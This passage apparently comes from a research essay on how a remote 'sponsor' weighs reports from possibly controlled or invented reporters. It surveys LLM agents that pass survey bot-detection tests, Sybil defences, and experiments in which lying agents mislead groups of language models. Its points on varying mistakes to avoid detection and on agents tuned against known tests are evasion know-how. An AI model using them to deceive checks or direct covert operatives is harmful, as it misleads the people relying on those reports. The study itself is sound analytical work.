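- Both give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 if there is one writer, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004 if there are two. A shared wrong answer multiplies the odds by 50.

If the sponsor initially puts the probability of a single writer at 1 per cent, one shared mistake raises it to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. About 18 shared right answers would be as strong evidence of a single writer as one shared mistake.

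The controller can respond by varying the mistakes. If he copies half of the answers and makes up the rest separately for each account, a shared mistake still multiplies the odds of copying by about 25, but each disagreement halves them, so five disagreements more than cancel it. If he gives each account its own mistakes at the natural rate, the answers contain no evidence of copying, and he can still have every account tell the same lie when it matters. Masterman's committee took similar care to keep its agents' reports from resembling each other.

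Honest people also make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. A shared error therefore points to a common cause, which may be a controller, a rumour or a bad map. The cause may not matter when weighing reports, because two reporters who share it count as about one source.

### People who do not exist

Maintaining many invented people, each with his own style and mistakes, used to take a patient writer. With language models, the writing takes very little effort. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent, run mainly on OpenAI's o4-mini model, that answers surveys as an invented person. Each invented person had an age, income, education and home state, and the agent kept a record of his earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them.

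Westwood gave the agent 20 standard questions for catching careless respondents and simple bots, and asked each one 300 times, with a new persona each time. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. Its less educated personas made more spelling mistakes. When a question called for something few people can do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, the agent usually declined to try. A typical survey cost about $0.05.

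Westwood acknowledges most of the study's limits. He generated most of the answers without filling in a live survey, and he had no human sample for comparison. The personas also never agreed with two statements on a scale that measures a taste for chaos, and a shared oddity of this kind can expose copies. Westwood found that a simple change to the instructions would remove this pattern.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, did include a human comparison. They gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several kinds of AI agent, and to respondents from seven online platforms. Five tests worked well, such as analyzing typing patterns or hiding instructions in transparent text that only software would read. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five.

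| Who took the survey | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People supervised in person | 2.4% |
| Respondents from Prolific | 6.0% |
| Respondents from five other platforms | 8.6% to 19.6% |
| Respondents from Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |
| Agents whose designers did not know the tests | 100% |
| An agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them | 0% |

The last figure covers only four of the tests, because the designer did not try to evade the fifth. Some of the platform respondents who failed may have been people who pasted in text.

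Other researchers think the danger to surveys is smaller. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, and about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific's detector had correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test the detector.

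Mechanical Turk is the worst source in both audits, but their results for the other sources differ considerably. A survey with an open link may do worse than any of them. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey from September 2025 that received 32 responses in three weeks and had 2,334 by some point in the fourth. Such a sudden increase is at least easy to notice, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

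For a hidden sponsor, the contrast between the last two rows of the table matters most. Detection worked on agents whose designers had not seen the tests but failed on the one whose designer had. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep changing their tests. But a doubled operative takes the sponsor's tests himself, including any new ones, and can describe them to his controller. This could help the controller invent other operatives.

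### When the opponent issues the documents

A state can issue genuine identity papers to its own officers under any names it likes, so for a sponsor hiding from that state, the certifying authority may be the opponent. A document check would still catch a fabricator who had no help from the passport office. Against the state, it would show only that the opponent was willing to vouch for each reporter, and it might make the sponsor more trusting than having no check.

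The sponsor could turn to a foreign or private authority that identifies people by iris scan. The scan doesn't depend on a passport, so a state that wanted ten credentials from an honest issuer would have to send ten people, not one officer posing as ten. A criminal gang or rival company is much less of a problem than a state, because it can forge or buy identity documents but can't simply issue them. The problem is greatest with a state on its own territory, where the sponsor's reporters live under that state's registry and perhaps know of no other.

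### Ten people and one source

Now suppose the state does send ten people, and one officer tells them all what to report. They will correctly pass every test of personhood, since each has their own face, fingerprints and home. But their reports about the bridge count as only one source, because they all come from the officer.

The designers of Sybil defences know this and set it aside. Jaffe and colleagues assume that the attacker has a limited number of real participants, and say that an attacker with enough of them could compromise any protection built into the system. If the ten people live in ten different towns, even a perfect version of Bazzi and Konjevod's location method would report ten distinct entities.

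Suppose the sponsor thinks the bridge is as likely to be open as closed, and asks ten reporters who are each right 80 per cent of the time. All ten say it is open. If the reporters are certainly independent, the odds that the bridge is open are 0.8¹⁰ to 0.2¹⁰, or about a million to one.

Now allow a 5 per cent chance that one controller directs all ten and has them say "open" whatever the truth. The probability of ten "open" reports is:

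- 0.95 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.05 ≈ 0.152 if the bridge is open
- 0.95 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.05 ≈ 0.050 if it is closed

The odds in favour of "open" fall from a million to one to about three to one. If only three reporters had all said "open", the odds would be higher, at about nine to one, given the same chance of a single controller. Ten honest people with this accuracy agree unanimously only about one time in nine, so complete agreement is some evidence of a single controller. A careful controller who wanted "open" believed would have two of the ten dissent, which raises the odds to nearly seven to one.

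In this example, adding reporters can't raise the odds above 20 to one, because the 5 per cent chance of a single controller stays the same however many people he directs. Tests of personhood can't reduce that chance. The sponsor would need evidence that its reporters are independent, such as different recruitment routes or a history of disagreement on questions that turned out to matter, but a patient controller can imitate some of that evidence.

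The weakest part of the argument is the assumed 5 per cent chance that one opponent controls all ten people. A sponsor that recruited them separately might reasonably think this much less likely. If the chance is one in 10,000, the ten unanimous reports give odds of about a thousand to one, which is enough for most purposes.

### What false and controlled people cost

The best reason to choose a low figure is expense. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is far easier than remaining undetected on a platform for months. Platforms such as Prolific keep a history of each participant, check his devices, and look for unusual patterns across everyone they recruit. An invented person has to build up a credible past and then stay consistent with it. (A leading journal rejected the reply. One of its authors works for Prolific and another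 used to advise the company.)

The best-disguised agent in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. A fraudster who lives on survey fees would lose money at that rate, but a government could easily afford it. If a daily report cost the same, six invented reporters would cost about $13,600 a year.

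Real people cost more because they need wages or continued intimidation, and Begoum's account suggests that supervising even one takes several staff. Regular errands that must be run in person add a recurring cost for each of them. But the sponsor usually pays for errands, so it may end up covering part of the opponent's costs, as the Germans did with GARBO.

These burdens seriously hinder a fabricator or a small gang. Whether they would deter a security service depends on how badly it wants to mislead the sponsor. The survey experiments can't settle that because they tested software that worked for an hour or less and did not have to supervise anyone.

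Rothschild and colleagues describe a test that would settle their own dispute. It would check whether AI agents can keep lasting identities on real survey platforms, in numbers large enough to change results, without leaving detectable signs. For the sponsor's problem, researchers would have to add real people who take orders. They could run a mock network for several months with three kinds of reporter: people working alone, invented people run by software, and groups of real people under one director. A judge who saw only what a hidden sponsor sees would try to work out which reporters had the same director. The researchers would record how often the judge was right, what each false reporter cost per month, and how both figures changed after one reporter revealed the tests. If a director could keep ten people consistent for a year for little more than their wages, and the judge did no better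 than chance, counting separate people would be very little protection against an opponent who could afford to hire them.

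## Can an AI system weigh conflicting reports and verify some itself?

A sponsor that knew exactly how many separate people it had would still have to decide whom to believe when they disagreed. In most of the formal models, it can use only the pattern of answers to decide. A language model can also read what the reporters wrote, judge whether it makes sense and look some of it up. Since 2025, researchers have been testing how groups of language models perform when some members are false, and their results appear to conflict.

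### Six weak members out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, linked seven AI agents in various networks and let them exchange and revise their answers. They also tested groups of seven simple agents with fixed answers, which could withstand two or three false members. Three is also the limit for a majority vote. The groups of language models usually got school mathematics right even when six of the seven were "malicious".

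But the six were less capable rather than dishonest. They ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than the honest member's GPT-4o-mini. In the published prompts, Zheng and colleagues asked for a helpful answer and did not tell any member to deceive. They used ten mathematics questions and ten about safety, such as requests that touch on privacy, chosen because weaker models tend to get them wrong. The table shows how often members were right before they talked and how often the group was right afterwards.

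| Network (one strong member, six weak) | Mathematics: members right at first | Mathematics: group right at the end | Safety: members right at first | Safety: group right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 63% | 70% | 23% | 20% |
| Tree | 67% | 70% | 33% | 30% |
| Random links | 70% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Layers | 69% | 70% | 33% | 90% |
| Everyone linked | 63% | 90% | 27% | 80% |
| Star, weak member at the centre | 71% | 80% | 23% | 10% |
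| Star, strong member at the centre | 64% | 90% | 34% | 90% |

On the mathematics problems, most of the weak members cast as traitors had the right answer. They must have been right at least 57 per cent of the time, even if the strong member never made a mistake, whereas six real traitors would all have given the same wrong number.

The safety questions are a better test because most members started out wrong. On these questions, the result depended heavily on who could talk to whom. The group answered nine of ten correctly with the strong member at the centre of a star network, but only one with a weak member there. Each figure rests on only ten questions, so one answer changes it by ten percentage points.

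Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight to confident members. In one version they measured confidence from the model's internal activity, using a classifier they had trained on right and wrong answers. Only one member in seven was right at the start, yet the group's final answer was right every time in every network. A sponsor cannot read a human reporter's internal activity, but it could ask him how confident he is. The other version did this with the models, and the group was right on the safety questions only 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

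### A number in which nobody has a stake

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) sets a task that sounds easier. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group has up to 50 rounds to agree on one of those numbers. No agent has a reason to prefer one number to another. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, and the group succeeds if all the honest ones then hold the same number.

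Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, running on two fairly small models, succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 games, none of which had a false member. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 per cent. All the agents could see each other's numbers, so a shared rule such as "take the lowest" would have settled each game in one round. The algorithms of Lamport and colleagues work because every loyal general follows such a rule, but these agents had to improvise one.

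Merely mentioning in the instructions that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4 per cent to 59.1 per cent.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Even one made the success rate fall sharply. The malicious agents could not send conflicting messages to different agents, as a traitorous general can, but they could keep the discussion going until time ran out. They rarely got the group to settle on a bad number.

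### Agents that mark each other's work

A third study shows what happens when a false member exploits the weighting by confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, had false agents send answers from a weak model and claim to be completely certain of them. They compared Zheng and colleagues' method with one in which each agent ignores such claims and does the following:

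1. It scores its own answer and every answer it receives.
2. It looks at the answers that score lower than its own and discards the worst of them, up to a fixed number.
3. It reconsiders its own answer in the light of the rest, and repeats the process for six rounds.

On 100 mathematics problems, with one false agent in seven, the honest agents' majority answer was right 78 or 79 per cent of the time when agents did their own scoring, and 38 to 49 per cent when they relied on stated confidence. The gap was wider in a test with four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, and three false agents. On a set of competition problems, the honest agents' majority answer was right 93.3 per cent of the time when agents did their own scoring and 10 per cent when they relied on stated confidence.

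All four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all of those problems before the discussion began, so the new method only limited the harm the discussion did. The strong agents would have done slightly better by ignoring everyone else. The weaker agents had more to gain, and in a test with two small open models, the weaker one improved from about 43 per cent to between 55 and 60 per cent.

Lee and colleagues say the method depends on how well agents can score an answer. An overconfident agent may give a correct answer a low score and stay wrong. The researchers also tested only one kind of false behaviour, in groups of seven and nine agents.

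### Does being able to check explain the difference?

A natural explanation for the conflict is that an agent can work out a mathematics answer for itself but cannot calculate which number the others will choose. A liar would then have little influence on its mathematics answer and a great deal on its choice of number.

Lee and colleagues provide the best support for this. They tested two methods on the same kinds of problem and against the same false behaviour, and the group did well only when the agents checked the answers. The other two studies support it less than they seem to. In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test, the agents had little to resist. Berdoz and colleagues' agents failed more than half the time even with no liar present, so much of their failure had another cause, probably poor coordination.

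The two studies also measure success differently. In one, the group succeeds if its answer is right, and in the other, if every honest agent ends up with the same number before the deadline. None of the three studies tested the explanation properly, which would require keeping the models, the group and the liars the same and changing only whether the agents could work out the answer.

A sponsor can tolerate reporters who never agree, because the sponsor makes the decision. The greater risk is that it will believe a lie about something it cannot see.

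### The turnip in the pantry

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *When Truth Is Distributed*. They wrote 120 short stories in which an object moves several times and each of five AI agents sees only some of the moves. The agents have to work out where the object ended up, which they can do only by believing each other. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and back to the pantry. Hannah and Lucas both see the last move.

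Each story ran twice on each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok-4.5. In the first run, every agent was honest. In the second, one of the two agents who had seen the last move lied about it. For example, Hannah might say that the turnip had since been moved back to the bottle. A majority of the four agents who were honest in both runs reached the truth in 72.5 per cent of the first runs and 14.2 per cent of the second. One liar among five agents caused this drop, although that is well within the share of liars that every voting threshold allows.

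The thresholds don't apply here because only two of the five agents had seen the last move. One of those two was lying. The other three endorsed the liar's version in 70.7 per cent of their statements and the honest witness's version in 25.4 per cent.

In a test with GPT-5.5, Yan and colleagues also removed the key witness before the discussion. When she left without saying anything useful, the other four found the truth in 93 of the 120 stories. When she left after giving her false account, they found it in about 37. The group did almost as well without her information, and her false account did most of its damage even though she wasn't there to defend it.

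In another variation, three extra agents were in a position like a sponsor's. They had seen nothing themselves, but they read the whole discussion and then gave their own verdicts. Staying out of the discussion made them more cautious, and they accepted the liar's version in only 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. It didn't make them better at finding the truth, which they reached in 32 runs, compared with 31 for the participants.

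Some of the failures may not be the models' fault. Lucas's honest report that the turnip went to the pantry doesn't contradict Hannah's claim that it moved again afterwards, so a careful reader might still be unsure. Yan and colleagues tried three kinds of lie, and invented later events did the most damage. They also ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, and more might help. They warn against applying their findings directly to human groups.

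### Thirty-two reports from one document

An AI sponsor must also notice when several reports come from one source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that it cannot always do so from the reports alone. Suppose two reporters, each right 70 per cent of the time, say that a bridge is open. The chance that it is open is 70 per cent if the second reporter copied the first, and 84.5 per cent if the two reports are independent. The sponsor sees the same reports either way, so any estimate based only on them will be off by at least seven percentage points in one of the two cases.

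Bara then had a small language model read invented company memos and estimate each company's revenue. A simple formula combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true figure 95 per cent of the time. The range did so 94 per cent of the time with one estimate, but only 26 per cent of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo, which the formula treated as independent. The extra estimates made the range much narrower but hardly improved accuracy, partly because the model tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time.

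Grouping similar reports did not solve the problem. The grouping program's count of separate sources rose by about 1.4 when Bara changed only the style of the reports' explanations, but barely changed when four real sources replaced one. Bara tested only one program on one artificial task, but a controller who can vary the style of his operatives' reports would benefit from the same weakness.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites earlier evaluations which found that the model and the setting affect how badly language models misjudge repeated evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes work by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred institutional sources, but repeating a claim from a less credible source reversed that preference, and a controller with six accounts can easily arrange such repetition.

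### Photographs, videos and documents

Work on semi-verified learning showed that a few facts a sponsor has verified itself would help it more than any method of weighing reports. An AI sponsor might get such facts from photographs and documents, if it can tell real ones from forgeries.

The results for photographs are mixed. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models as detectors of artificial faces. The best, GPT-5.2, was right 78.8 per cent of the time on average. Images made by Gemini 3, one of the newer generators, were the hardest to detect. The six models together detected them 50.4 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would.

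*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) is more encouraging, but it also reports that the models are less well calibrated than people, so their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right. The artificial portraits dated from July 2025, and the researchers tested the detectors about a year later. A sponsor would more often have to check new kinds of forgery with a detector that predates them.

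Suppose one photograph in ten is false, and a detector is right about 78.8 per cent of both real and false ones. If it calls a photograph false, the chance that the photograph is false is only 29 per cent, because the detector also misjudges some of the many real photographs. If it calls a photograph real, the chance that it is false falls from 10 per cent to 3 per cent. These verdicts are useful evidence, but they are not ground truth. If the detector were only 50.4 per cent accurate, the sponsor would learn almost nothing from its verdict.

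Forgers had made less progress with identity documents, at least at the start of 2026. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several publicly available image generators and found that they could imitate a document's appearance but not its structure or the details that forensic examiners look for. Image generators improve quickly, so this finding may already be out of date. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns of a "Reality Gap" between detectors' performance on benchmarks and in use. A controller who works for a state can also avoid the need for forgery by issuing real documents.

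Researchers have started to check videos against evidence from outside the recording. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting video misinformation with the help of searches. Searching can expose an old video with a new caption, for example, even if the footage is unaltered. It helps much less if nobody else recorded or wrote about the event.

Even a perfect detector would establish only that a camera took the picture. A doubled operative can stand at the bridge and take a real photograph at an hour his controller chose. A photograph of the damage from the explosion MI5 staged in Wealdstone would also have passed any authenticity test.

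### What the public can see

The value of an AI system's checks depends on what kind of fact is in dispute. Anyone can check some facts, such as the weather in a town, a railway timetable or the date a company moved office. An AI sponsor can look up many of these quickly and in many languages, so a fabricator would run a serious risk of being caught. It would probably have noticed GARBO's out-of-date timetable and muddled expenses.

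Public reports can also share a single source, though. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* points out that many news outlets print the same agency story or press release, and that newsrooms with a two-source rule count independent sources rather than publications. If ten websites report that a bridge is open, they may all be relying on one official announcement, which the opponent may have written if it is a government.

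Other facts can only be checked in person. An AI sponsor can hire someone to do this, but that person is another reporter. Their photograph is independent evidence only if the controller has not corrupted them too.

Perhaps only the operative and his controller know the fact the sponsor most needs. Suppose the police arrested him on Tuesday, recruited him and released him the same night. On Wednesday he is in the right town, he describes the weather correctly, and his photographs are real. Every public fact the sponsor checks will support him, because his controller has no reason to let him lie about anything public. A system that checked a thousand such facts might trust him more than an honest operative who was careless about dates.

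This limits the benefit of better models. Models that search and reason better will expose more fabricators and catch a controller who makes mistakes, but they cannot recover a fact that has left no trace outside the two people who know it. Experiments with language models cannot show how often a turned operative leaves no trace, because that depends on human behaviour.

### From AI peers to human operatives

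All of these experiments on weighing reports used either AI agents that exchanged text or one model that read invented documents. None of the agents had visited a site in person, such as a bridge, and none was motivated by money or fear of prison. The experiments also did not include a controller who studied one sponsor for months.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Douceur's Sybil attack to describe an AI agent that registers under several names and praises itself to others. It also applies the term to an agent that compromises other agents and acts through them, which is close to what a controller does with doubled operatives. Chu's *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reviews 116 papers and sorts the threats into seven layers, from the underlying model to governance. None of the layers is devoted to people an agent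 has hired.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls AI agents' use of hiring platforms under-researched. Mehta and Deshkumar study people whom AI agents might hire, but they ask what harm an agent could do through its workers, while a sponsor has to worry about harm from its workers. Bara's definition covers reports from people, although the tests used only a language model. Bara also cites a 2016 disaster-response system by Ramchurn and colleagues that combined reports from different sources, considered which ones might share an origin, and tracked where information came from. The system comes fairly close to a sponsor with human reporters, but it did not have to detect spies.

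A brief search found no work that applies Byzantine or Sybil results to people who take orders from an AI system, so applying them to an AI sponsor is an inference. The theorems about counting hold for any reporters who meet their conditions, whether processors or people. The experiments are harder to transfer because language models played both the reporters and the judge. In the sponsor's case, only the judge would be a language model, so the most relevant result is probably the one about Yan and colleagues' three observers.
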